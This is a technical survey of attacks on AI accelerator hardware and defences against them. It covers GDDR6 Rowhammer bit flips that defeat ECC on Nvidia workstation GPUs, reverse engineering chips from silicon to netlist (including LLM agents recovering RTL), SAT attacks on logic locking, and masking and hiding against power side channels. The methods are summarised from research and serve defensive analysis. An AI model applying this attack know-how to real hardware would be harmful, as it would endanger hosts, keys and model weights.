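TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that Nvidia advised customers in July 2025 to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits with the data so that the GPU can repair errors. Many users leave ECC off because it takes up about 6 per cent of the memory and, in the GPUHammer tests, slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. ECC was enough to stop GPUHammer and the three attacks of April 2026.

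The usual type of code corrects one flipped bit and detects two. A very small version stores a single bit four times, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. Suppose the memory contains 0000:

| Flipped bits | Pattern read | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000, the nearest valid pattern |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid patterns are equally near |
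| 3 | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, which is wrong |

After three flips, the data looks like a different valid pattern with a single error, so the code "repairs" it by flipping a fourth bit and gives no warning. Practical codes protect many more bits with fewer check bits, but they have the same weakness.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had to hammer the memory much harder than earlier attacks to get several flips close together. Those attacks opened the row next to the victim about as often as the decoy rows used to evade the memory's defence. Reading the neighbouring row more often did not help by itself, because the GPU merged repeated reads by the same group of threads, so the team spread the reads across different groups and different parts of the row. They also found that the defence acts only about once every 72 refresh commands, which left more time for hammering. They could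 open the neighbouring row about 110,000 times between refreshes, roughly nine times the number needed to flip the weakest cells.

With ECC off, they spent 24 hours on each of four banks per card:

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
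| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

The 16-byte blocks matter because Lin and colleagues infer that Nvidia protects each one with a single byte of check bits. Nvidia does not publish its error-correcting code, but it must differ in some detail from the one they infer. Eight check bits can guarantee detection of every double error for at most 120 bits of data, and each block holds 128.

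The team then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. They caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected. The triple flip let them take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

Detected errors were also useful to the attacker. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop all programs after such an error, and it keeps using the corrupted data until then. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions suitable for attacking the page tables. With the IOMMU off, the team gained administrator rights on the host in less than a millisecond and kept them after the GPU stopped.

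An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service has an easier task. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each required a reset. On a cloud server, where recovery can take around 20 minutes, the resets could make the GPU unavailable for more than a fifth of the time. The GPU normally replaces a faulty row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares, and the attack used up one bank's spares within 18 hours.

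The paper demonstrates that the attack can gain administrator rights with ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the team rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. The A5000 would probably be an easier target, because it had many more double and triple flips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports that the attack gains these rights on all four cards with ECC on.

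Nvidia issued a security notice about GPUThor in August 2026. OSG (2026), which sent the guidance to its security contacts, says the attack has no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

### Which GPUs are not known to be affected

None of these attacks has flipped bits in a data-centre GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30. GPUThor also failed on several cards without HBM: the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, a laptop RTX 3080 and Ada-generation workstation cards. The researchers did not test the H100 or Nvidia's later Blackwell data-centre GPUs.

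These results are encouraging but do not prove that the cards are immune. The GPUThor team tested only 1 GB of memory on each unaffected card, using patterns it had developed for GDDR6 on older cards. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in an early type of HBM flipped after about 20,000 openings, not far above the threshold for the A6000. Memory in the H100 and later GPUs has error correction on the memory die, which may hide single flips from researchers without preventing multiple flips.

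The risk also depends on how a provider shares its GPUs. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, and confidential computing assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine. The GPUHammer paper predicts that either would prevent one customer from corrupting another's model, because their data would never be in the same memory bank. It does not test other Rowhammer attacks on these configurations.

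### Stronger protection for memory

A stronger error-correcting code could repair several flipped bits at once, and some servers already use codes that can recover data after a whole memory chip fails. Stronger codes require more check bits and memory traffic than the present code.

Refresh management addresses the cause of the flips. The memory controller counts how often a bank opens its rows, and gives the memory extra time to refresh vulnerable rows when the count gets high. Newer designs count the openings of each row separately. Refresh management is part of the memory standard, but it only works if the controller uses it, and Hu and colleagues cite research showing that processors with DDR5 memory do not. The extra refreshes can also create a new side channel. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used refresh management to spy on activity in GPU memory.

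Another option is to give each page-table entry an integrity tag, so that the GPU can reject any entry changed by a bit flip. This would block the known routes to the host, but would not protect weights or program code elsewhere in memory. Researchers have designed such protection for ordinary processors, but its overhead on GPUs is still unknown.

Operators can meanwhile watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which GPUs already count. Monitoring takes almost no resources, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. It also counts a miscorrected triple bit flip as a successful correction.

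## Can an AI chip's design be read from the silicon?

An attacker who is willing to destroy a chip can strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer and reconstruct the circuit from the pictures. The result is a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Counterfeiters and other attackers want the netlist, but a buyer can also compare it with the original design to look for a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or production. Torrance and James, in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, note that US law allows people to take chips apart for teaching, analysis and evaluation, and that Japan and the European Union have similar laws.

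### From the package to a netlist

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering. They divide the recovery of a netlist into five stages:

1. Sample preparation. The analyst dissolves the package in acid or mills off its lid. They often cut one chip in half to see how thick the layers are and what they consist of, then remove the layers of another by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions.
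2. Imaging. A scanning electron microscope photographs each newly exposed layer.
3. Stitching and stacking. The microscope covers only a small area at a time, so software joins many overlapping pictures into one image per layer, then lines up the layers.
4. Segmentation. Software works out which parts of each image are wires, transistors or vias, the vertical connections between layers.
5. Netlist extraction. Software identifies the gates, often by comparing them with a library of known shapes, and follows the wires and vias from one gate to the next.

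Mistakes in the early stages carry through to the netlist. Polishing slightly too far permanently destroys part of a layer, and a speck of dust can hide a wire, so a perfect result requires several copies of the chip. During segmentation, mislabelling a few pixels between two wires can make them look connected, even though hundreds of wrong pixels along the edge of a wire may change nothing. Researchers often report only how closely the pixel labels match the correct ones, which Karadağ and colleagues consider a poor guide to whether the circuit is right.

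Engineers once did the segmentation by hand, and Torrance and James describe them crawling across the floor to mark up taped-together photographs. Neural networks now do much of this work, and *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that they extract complex structures better than older image-processing methods. But a network trained on one chip often does badly on another, because shapes, materials and image quality differ. More varied training images would help, but companies rarely release pictures of their chips. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) tries to solve this problem by letting several owners train a shared network without showing one another their images. Karadağ and colleagues expect people will still have to correct the segmentation by hand.

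An attacker doesn't need a microscope to read the design of an accelerator on an FPGA, because the FPGA typically loads the design from a file in a separate memory chip each time it starts. The attacker can copy that file from the board. Most modern FPGAs support encryption of the file, but Karadağ and colleagues cite several attacks that broke or bypassed it, some through power measurements. The attacker then has to work out what each bit in the file controls. Public tools can do this for some FPGA families, though not completely.

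### How close published work has come to current chips

Chip generations have names such as 28 nm or 10 nm, which no longer correspond to any one measurement on the chip. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that named the generation studied and 39 that did not. Most of the 40 covered generations from 180 to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that came into use around 2012. None covered the type that began to replace FinFETs in 2022. Nvidia's H100 uses FinFETs several generations newer than the first ones.

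RAVEN, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, went further and aimed to analyse 10 nm chips in full. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds on this work. The team starts from the back of the chip to reach the transistors and the thinnest wiring first. They grind the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres and remove the rest with a gas that stops at the insulation between the transistors. They then remove the wiring one layer at a time with a beam of argon ions. The material under the beam gives off ultraviolet light, which shows when they have reached the next layer.

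The method worked across the full chip, but not perfectly. Some areas, including capacitors that built up electric charge, wore away more slowly than their surroundings and kept remnants of the layer above. The brightness of individual wires also varied so much that conventional segmentation software could hardly trace them. Neural networks looked more promising in early tests.

In the German project RESEC, the chip manufacturer Infineon, the Technical University of Munich and two Fraunhofer institutes worked on a complete process for chips of 40 nm and below. *Multi-Partner Project* (Lippmann, Baehr et al., 2025) reports the project's advances in sample preparation, image analysis and netlist analysis. An earlier paper from the project, *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions*, describes a trial on a design with experimental hardware Trojans.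 A Fraunhofer talk, *Homogenous Delayering*, covers chips down to 7 nm. Delayering is only the first of the five stages, so success at 7 or 10 nm does not mean that anyone has recovered a complete netlist from such a chip.

Governments may be able to do more than public research shows. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues note that most practical use is in national security and supply-chain checks. Public results are also hard to verify. The team found 30 sets of published software or data among the 187 papers, and could reproduce the key results of only seven. Most of the other attempts failed because something was missing, such as chip images or labelled data, so the low number is evidence of poor sharing rather than false results.

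X-rays can image a chip's wiring without removing its layers. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) cites an experiment that resolved details of 14.6 nm in a 22 nm chip. The experiment used ptychography, which scans the chip with overlapping spots of X-rays and calculates an image from the way they scatter. According to *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), the bright beam this requires is typically available only at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that commercial laboratory instruments typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre. That is far too coarse for the finest wiring in an AI chip. The chip may also stop working. In the tabletop system that the spectrometer paper proposes, this happens during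 preparation, although researchers can measure the same sample again.

### How long it would take to photograph a data-centre GPU

The H100's die has an area of 814 mm². Suppose a microscope records one pixel for every 5 nm, which puts roughly three pixels across the narrowest wires, and captures ten million pixels a second. The number of pixels in one layer is

814 × 10¹² nm² / (5 nm)² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³

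or 33 trillion, and photographing them takes about 38 days. If the chip has 15 layers to photograph, one electron beam needs about a year and a half.

Imaging is much faster with a microscope that scans many beams side by side. DiBattista and colleagues used one, and some commercial instruments have 61 beams. An analyst can also save time by photographing the upper layers with larger pixels, because the wires get wider towards the top of a chip. Pixels of 20 nm reduce the time for a layer by a factor of 16.

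| Beams | One layer at 5 nm | 15 layers at 5 nm | 5 layers at 5 nm and 10 at 20 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 days | 565 days | 212 days |
| 10 | 4 days | 57 days | 21 days |
| 61 | 15 hours | 9 days | 3.5 days |

The table gives the imaging time if every beam runs at full speed and the microscope never pauses to move or refocus. If neighbouring pictures overlap by 10 per cent in both directions, the number of pixels rises by almost a quarter, which adds more time. At one byte per pixel, 15 layers at 5 nm would also produce about 490 terabytes of images. The time and storage needed are substantial, but a well-funded laboratory could provide them.

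Preparing such a large die evenly is probably harder than photographing it. A square die of 814 mm² is about 28.5 mm wide, and its thinnest layers are only tens of nanometres thick. Removing 30 nm evenly across that width is like scraping a millimetre of soil off a field almost a kilometre across. One stitched image published by DiBattista and colleagues covers about 64 by 50 micrometres, roughly 1/250,000 of the area of an H100 die, though it illustrates their method and not its limit. Every layer would have to be exposed cleanly across the whole die, and a mistake would mean starting again with another expensive GPU.

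### From a sea of gates to a working description

A netlist taken from silicon has no names and no visible structure, and researchers often call it a sea of gates. Analysts first divide the gates into groups, then work out what each group does, such as adding or counting. Next, they combine the groups into a description of the calculation, and finally they ask what purpose the calculation serves in the product.

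Several clues help with the first two steps. Registers that share a control signal probably hold bits of the same number. A chain of gates that passes a carry from one bit to the next suggests an adder. Control circuits often contain loops, because their next state depends on the present one. Once analysts have guessed what a group of gates does, they can use software to prove that the guess is correct.

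An AI accelerator should be easier to understand than its size suggests, because it repeats the same multiplier thousands of times. An analyst who understands one multiplier can look for copies of it. The control logic and the root of trust are much less repetitive.

*A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes the field's move from manual work to graph theory and machine learning. But Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all methods assume an error-free netlist, and netlists recovered from silicon usually contain errors. Even one wrong connection in a million would leave a thousand errors in a billion connections. Most research also covers only the first two steps, and experts still do much of the rest by hand.

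Language models have recently begun to do some of this work. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) used them in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* to turn netlists into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the readable form in which engineers write a design. A long chain of gates might become the expression "counter + 1". Giving a model the whole netlist at once usually failed, so the team divided it into cones, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of a group of related registers.

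Separate agents rewrite the cones, and a program checks mathematically that each new version behaves like the original gates. If it does not, the program returns an example where the two differ, and the agent tries again. Other agents then combine the pieces. The program also checks every later change, so a wrong answer cannot enter the result.

Code that copied the netlist gate by gate would pass these checks without showing how the design works. Efe and colleagues therefore also required the new code to contain fewer than 40 per cent as many basic logic operations as the netlist. Their method met both conditions for 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 when the models received the whole netlist. The median run with a low-cost model cost less than one dollar.

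An earlier version of the method succeeded in one of two runs on the largest design, which had 20,794 gates. Each run cost about $25. At the same price per gate, a billion gates would cost about $1.2 million, but this only indicates the scale, because proofs can become much harder as designs grow. The tests also used only error-free netlists.

In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents layout files, the drawings from which a factory makes a chip. One agent took less than ten minutes to recover an exact working model of a 7 nm accelerator for softmax, a function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The agent wrote its own software to extract the netlist from the layout, noticed that it had missed a metal layer, and corrected the error.

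This is an impressive result for a circuit from an AI chip, but it started from a layout file, which has none of the dust, uneven polishing or blurred wires found in images of a real chip. Someone at the factory already has such a file, but the owner of a finished chip must first reconstruct it from the silicon in a laboratory. Language models have therefore made only the last part of the process much easier.

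### Why a small part of the chip may be enough

An attacker who wants to extract a key or disable a restriction can ignore the multipliers and study only the relevant circuit, which may be a key store, a group of fuses or the gates that check a licence. At 5 nm per pixel, an image of 1 mm² has 40 billion pixels, so a single beam could photograph one layer in 67 minutes and 15 layers in about 17 hours. Infrared views through the back of the die can help the attacker find the right area, because large blocks such as memories look regular.

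*CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare such goals. It scores the severity of an attack from 0 to 10, based on how easy the attack is and how much damage it does. Ease depends on who carries out the attack, how much of the chip they must reconstruct, what they already know about it, how difficult the remaining steps are, and whether they need access to the supply chain. The team based the weights on interviews with specialists, using 19 interviews for most questions. The specialists gave damage more weight than ease.

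| Goal | What the attacker must recover | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read keys from unprotected permanent memory | Separate images of the memory | 7.36 |
| Aim a laser at an encryption circuit | The positions of its registers | 4.42 |
| Find a weak algorithm and exploit it | The function of one module | 3.91 |
| Copy a multiplier design | The function of one module | 2.17 |

Reading the memory scores highest because the attacker gains control of the whole device and can skip most of the process, including stitching the pictures together. This case assumes that the designer left the keys unprotected, so it shows why designers should protect them but is not evidence that AI chips have this weakness. Designers can make the attack harder by encrypting the memory or using a type that is hard to read under a microscope. They can also have the chip derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations, which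 leaves no stored pattern to photograph.

Copying the multiplier gets the lowest score, 2.17, mainly because Hepp and colleagues count little damage beyond the loss of the design itself, though they acknowledge that the designer could suffer significant economic harm. For a company whose main asset is an accelerator design, that score is probably too low.

The laser attack used reverse engineering to guide a fault attack, and it requires two identical chips. The researchers stripped one down to the transistor gates, photographed it and used pattern recognition to find the registers of an encryption circuit. They then knew where to aim the laser on the other chip, which made the fault attack several hundred times faster. The registers are in the same place on every chip of that model, so an attacker has to find them only once, even if each chip has its own key.

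Torrance and James, who worked for the analysis company Chipworks, describe how a team extracted encryption keys from the protected memory of a chip with 12,000 gates. The team reconstructed the whole circuit and found that the factory's test circuits could almost read the memory. They then opened part of the package on another copy of the chip and changed a single connection with an ion beam, which made the test port output the keys.

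Reconstructing everything was practical because the chip was so small. On a GPU, an attacker would first have to find the test and memory circuits. But test circuits are a natural place to look in any large chip, because manufacturers need them to check parts they cannot reach from the outside.

### Hiding what the gates do

Designers can make a netlist harder to understand by rearranging its gates without changing what the circuit does. This offers little protection against language models. It did not stop Efe and colleagues' method on the designs they tested. Zhou and colleagues found no significant effect on how often agents completed their tasks, but with only 4 to 10 valid runs per condition, they could have detected only a large difference. One of their two agents took longer, with its median time on one task rising from 93 to 194 minutes under the strongest form of rearrangement.

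Stronger defences hide some of the design even from an attacker who has perfect photographs of the chip. Camouflaging, for example, makes gates with different functions look the same under a microscope. Two gates may have identical wiring, but one has contacts that do not conduct.

Logic locking adds gates that depend on a secret key. A simple lock inserts an XOR gate into a wire. The gate passes the signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The designer arranges the rest of the circuit so that it works only with the right key. The designer loads the key after the factory has made the chip, so the factory has the complete layout without the key that determines the circuit's full function.

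Both defences held up when Efe and colleagues attacked netlists without a working chip. Their method could produce readable code for a locked circuit, but the key remained unknown in that code, and they could not tell if a key was wrong. Locks that open after a particular sequence of inputs did worse, because a language model correctly guessed the sequences.

### How a working chip gives away its key

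An attacker who can buy the finished product can test guesses on a working chip. For example, a circuit might have three inputs, a, b and c, and two camouflaged gates. The first gate combines a and b, and the second combines that result with c. Each gate is either AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, or OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. If 0 stands for AND and 1 for OR, the two unknown functions form a two-bit key.

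| Key | Gates | Output for a, b, c = 0, 0, 1 | Output for a, b, c = 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | AND, AND | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | AND, OR | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | OR, AND | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | OR, OR | 1 | 1 |
| | Working chip | 1 | 0 |

The attacker first applies 0, 0, 1. The chip outputs 1, which rules out the keys 00 and 10. The two remaining keys give different outputs for 1, 0, 0, so the attacker applies that next. The chip outputs 0, which leaves only 01, so the attacker has found the key using two of the eight possible inputs.

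In a larger circuit, the attacker leaves the choice of inputs to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If C(X, K) is the output of the circuit for input X and key K, the solver looks for an input and two keys such that

C(X, K₁) ≠ C(X, K₂)

where both keys agree with all the answers so far. The attacker applies this input to the working chip, adds the answer to the formula and runs the solver again. When the solver finds no further input, every remaining key makes the circuit behave correctly. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik used this method against logic locking in 2015. It can be very fast because one answer may rule out a huge number of keys at once.

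The attack usually requires a way to set the chip's registers and read them out, which test circuits often provide. Closing this access after production makes the attack harder but is not a complete defence. In 2017, El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara published an attack on camouflaged circuits that does not need this access.

Some later locks ensure that each input rules out only one wrong key. With a 64-bit key, the attacker might then need up to 2⁶⁴ answers, which would take about 585,000 years at a million answers a second. But a wrong key then spoils the output for very few inputs, so a pirated chip might work almost perfectly. Attackers can also search the netlist for the extra locking circuit and remove it.

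*Designing with Deception* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2025) uses covert gates instead, which contain transistors that are permanently on or off but look normal in an electron microscope. A gate may appear to combine two signals while ignoring one of them. Any gate that looks the same could be covert, so the attacker has to treat them all as unknown, which greatly increases the number of possible keys. In tests on small circuits, the solver often ran out of time or memory, though it typically broke conventional locks of similar size within milliseconds.

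Fan and colleagues also use covert gates to make one circuit resemble another. They suggest disguising a laser detector as an encryption circuit, so that an attacker who aims a laser at it causes the chip to erase its data. The first version of their method could handle only about 200 nodes at a time. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (Fan, Rushevich and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by dividing larger designs into parts.

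Both papers state that nobody has published a successful reverse-engineering of covert gates. That is encouraging, but may partly reflect how few people have tried. The protection also depends on the permanently fixed transistors staying invisible, and Hepp and colleagues mention another imaging technique that reveals differences in electric charge on a delayered chip and can expose some hidden changes to transistors. Fan, Koblah and Forte leave fault injection and side channels out of their tests, although an attacker with a working chip could use both.

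All of these defences add gates, power use or delay, which is easier to accept in a small root of trust than in thousands of multipliers that have to run as fast as possible. Locking has a further weakness, because a working chip needs access to its key, and an attacker who can read the key from memory does not need a solver to find it.

Split manufacturing hides part of a chip's design from the factory that makes its transistors. That factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a second, more trusted one adds the upper layers, so the first never sees all the connections. It can guess some of the missing ones, because designers usually place connected gates close together to keep wires short. The two factories' processes must also fit together very precisely, which is difficult with the fine wiring of an advanced AI chip. The finished chip contains every layer, so split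 manufacturing doesn't stop a buyer from taking it apart to read the design.

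## How can a chip be made to leak less?

Correlation power analysis works because an attacker can predict some of the numbers inside a chip, and the chip's power use depends on those numbers. Designers can respond in two ways. Masking splits each number into random parts, so that the attacker's predictions no longer match what the chip processes. Hiding keeps the numbers as they are but makes the signal weaker, noisier or harder to line up across measurements. Designers of encryption chips have worked on both for over 20 years, but a neural network contains far more arithmetic than a cipher, and that arithmetic is less suited to these defenses.

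### How masking works

Suppose a chip calculates modulo 16, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by 16. It has to multiply an input of 11 by a weight of 3. It first draws a random number from 0 to 15, say 6, and subtracts it from 11 to get 5. The numbers 6 and 5 are shares of the input. The chip multiplies each share by the weight:

3 × 6 = 18, which leaves 2

3 × 5 = 15

The results 2 and 15 add up to 17, which leaves a remainder of 1. The unmasked calculation gives 3 × 11 = 33, which also leaves a remainder of 1.

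The next time the input is 11, the chip might draw 14, and the other share would be 13. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, whatever the input, so one share alone reveals nothing about the input. An attacker who knows the input and correctly guesses the weight will predict a result of 1, but the chip never stores that number. The chip keeps the shares separate until the end of the network, because adding them earlier would bring the signal back.

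Weighted sums are cheap to mask because multiplying the shares separately gives the right total:

w(a + b) = wa + wb

The chip does the same sum once for each share, either one after the other or in two copies of the circuit.

The example works well partly because 3 is odd. With a weight of 4, the products can only be 0, 4, 8 or 12, which contain one 1-bit on average instead of two. The average signal would reveal something about the weight even though the input is masked. Most published designs avoid this by using binarized networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1. For ordinary weights, the designer would have to split the weights too, which turns each multiplication into four and requires more random numbers to add the results safely.

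### Why activation functions and floating-point numbers are harder

After each weighted sum, a network applies an activation function, such as the one that turns negative numbers into zero. The chip has to determine whether the sum is negative, which it can't do from either share alone. In arithmetic modulo 16, the numbers 8 to 15 can stand for −8 to −1. Shares of 2 and 15 add up to 1, which is positive, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, which stands for −6.

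To find the sign without adding the shares, the chip works through them bit by bit. It uses Boolean masking, which splits a bit a into two random bits with a = a₀ ⊕ a₁. An XOR gate is easy to mask because the chip can treat the shares separately. An AND gate is not:

a·b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

One gate becomes four, plus others that mix in fresh random bits. Timing also matters, because if a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ are combined before the random bit arrives, the circuit briefly calculates a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁), which equals a₀b and so depends on the secret b. Designers prevent these short-lived values, known as glitches, with registers that hold signals back until all of them have arrived.

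Neural networks have another problem that ciphers don't, because their integers normally don't wrap around as they do in modular arithmetic. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019), in *MaskedNet*, considered an 8-bit input from which the chip subtracts a random 8-bit number. The result is positive 75 per cent of the time if the input is above 128, but only 25 per cent of the time if it is below 128. The sign of a single share therefore reveals something about the input.

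Members of the same group later solved this in *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) by training binarized networks to work with modulo arithmetic throughout. Accuracy fell from 99.04 to 98.77 per cent on handwritten digits, and from 88.60 to 87.83 per cent on small colour pictures. The change lets the chip add numbers in arithmetic shares, as in the example with 6 and 5, and use Boolean masking only where necessary. On an FPGA, a 15-bit adder with Boolean masking takes about 716 lookup tables, the small configurable circuits that make up the chip's logic, and 45 random bits per clock cycle. With arithmetic shares, masking the adder takes only 5 to 10 extra lookup tables and 15 random bits.

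Floating-point arithmetic doesn't wrap around either, and it rounds results. Suppose a chip hides 0.1 by splitting it into 8 and −7.9. The nearest 16-bit floating-point number to −7.9 is about −7.898, so the shares add up to about 0.102. A smaller mask would reduce the error but hide less, because an attacker could learn more about the size of the original number from a share's exponent. A designer could instead apply Boolean masking to the 16 stored bits, but then the multiplication, the alignment of exponents and the rounding would all need masked gates. These problems are a serious obstacle to masking large models, which mostly run in floating point.

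### What masked neural networks have cost

| Design | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | FPGA, up to 1,024 additions at once | 2.7 times the lookup tables, 2.3 times the running time |
| BoMaNet | FPGA, one adder | 5.4 times the lookup tables, 6.8 times the registers, 3.5 per cent more time |
| ModuloNET | FPGA, one adder | 3 times the lookup tables, 4.5 times the registers, almost no extra time |
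| MIT accelerator | Silicon, 28 nm | 64 per cent more area, 5.5 times the energy |

MaskedNet masked only part of the calculation and used hiding for the sign bit. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) then masked every operation. The small increase in its running time is a little misleading. The masked adder took 100 cycles to produce a result, and the chip avoided waiting by working on 101 sums in turn. Storing those unfinished sums took up about two thirds of the extra lookup tables. The unprotected design was also slow to begin with, because it did all additions on one adder and needed almost 3 million cycles to classify a single digit. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes a version with a faster adder, which leaves fewer unfinished sums to store.

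The MIT chip, described in *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, uses a type of masking designed to stay safe despite glitches. It runs at 125 MHz and measures 0.159 mm². Nvidia's H100 die is about 5,000 times as large. None of these masked designs comes close to the size of a data-centre accelerator, and scaling them up would take a lot of energy and random bits. If masking a GPU's arithmetic also took 5.5 times the energy, the GPU could do less than a fifth as much work within the same power limit. Ten thousand adders, each with its own 15 random bits, would need 150,000 new random bits every clock cycle.

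Later work has mostly reduced the overhead of masking on small devices. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more efficient way to extract the sign bit in software and improved performance by 42 per cent over earlier software masking, again for a binarized network. Mohammadi and colleagues also mention a masked accelerator for fixed-point numbers, so the method isn't limited to weights of 1 and −1.

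### How an attacker can combine the shares

Two shares protect against an attacker who looks at the average signal. They don't hide how much the signal varies. For a single masked bit, the total number of ones in the two shares is:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Ones in total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Always 1 | 1 |

The averages are the same, but in a second-order attack the attacker subtracts the average from each measurement and squares the result, which gives 1 for a secret 0 and 0 for a secret 1. An ordinary attack on MaskedNet needed 200 traces with the masking off and failed with 100,000 with it on, but a second-order attack on the masked activation function succeeded with about 3,700. Dubey and colleagues measured on a board with very little noise, so a real product should take more traces to break, but the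 100,000-trace figure still overstates the protection.

A chip can use three or more shares to stop second-order attacks. With three shares, each masked AND gate computes nine products instead of four, and an attacker can still try to combine all three.

### Hiding the signal

Balanced logic gives each gate a twin that produces the opposite result. Both start every cycle at 0, so exactly one of them switches to 1 regardless of the data. This works only if the twins and their wires are almost identical. In MaskedNet, which used balanced logic for the sign bit, the remaining difference was visible after 40,000 traces. A probe close to the chip may also pick up one twin more strongly than the other.

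Shuffling performs a neuron's multiplications in a new random order each time. If there are ten possible positions, an attacker who looks at one moment sees the targeted multiplication in only a tenth of the traces. But the attacker can add up the signal from all ten positions, which always includes the targeted multiplication along with noise from the other nine. Shuffling also requires operations that run one after another, so *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) considers it incompatible with GPUs and TPUs. At best, it can be used between blocks of parallel work.

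*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that shuffling multiplications doesn't stop an attacker from identifying the activation function by its timing. Disguising that timing adds little overhead. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), one method of doing so added between 2.8 and 11 per cent for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

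Randomly changing the computation can itself leak information. MACPruning, a defence that Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, randomly skips input pixels that matter little to the result, so the traces no longer line up and the attacker doesn't know which products are in the sum. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) built their own microcontroller version because the original code was not public. The program checked whether each pixel was important and, if not, whether to skip it. Important pixels, unimportant pixels that were processed, and skipped pixels therefore left patterns of different lengths in the trace. The team used these patterns to find the important multiplications, joined them together and ran an ordinary correlation analysis. Among the first eight weights of each first-layer neuron, they recovered 96 per cent of the important ones. They also outline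 an attack on a version without these visible checks, which would still treat important pixels differently from the rest.

Kurian and colleagues protected Google's Edge TPU without changing the hardware. They trained several versions of each layer, with different weights but about the same accuracy, and chose one version of each at random for every run. With two versions of each of ten layers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible networks. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the protected models ran 2.6 to 5.6 times slower. One reason is that the TPU's compiler requires fixed weights for image-filtering layers, so the chip has to calculate every version in random order and discard all the results but one. An attacker may not need to recover every version, because any combination of them makes a working network.

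An on-chip voltage regulator can smooth the current that the chip draws, so a meter in the supply line picks up less of the circuits' activity. It offers less protection against a probe above the chip, because the current between the regulator and the circuits still varies with the data.

Shielding is most useful against an antenna at a distance. Horvath and colleagues expect a metal shield alone to stop the far-field leakage they found in Kraken. For attacks with a probe at the chip, they recommend masking or shuffling, since someone with full physical access can remove a shield. They didn't test either defence on a GPU. Metal should also help against ModelSpy, but masking would not, because masked layers still read and write memory in a recognisable order. Dummy memory traffic could disguise that order, but it would use bandwidth that the model needs.

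### Why plain noise only buys time

A chip can also make noise deliberately. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a design that uses ring oscillators, small loops of gates that switch continuously. The attacker's answer is to collect more traces. If the true correlation ρ has to be four times the chance level of about 1/√n to stand out, the attacker needs

n = 16/ρ²

An attacker needs 1,600 traces when the correlation is 0.1 and 160,000 when it is 0.01. Making the correlation ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of traces needed by about a hundred.

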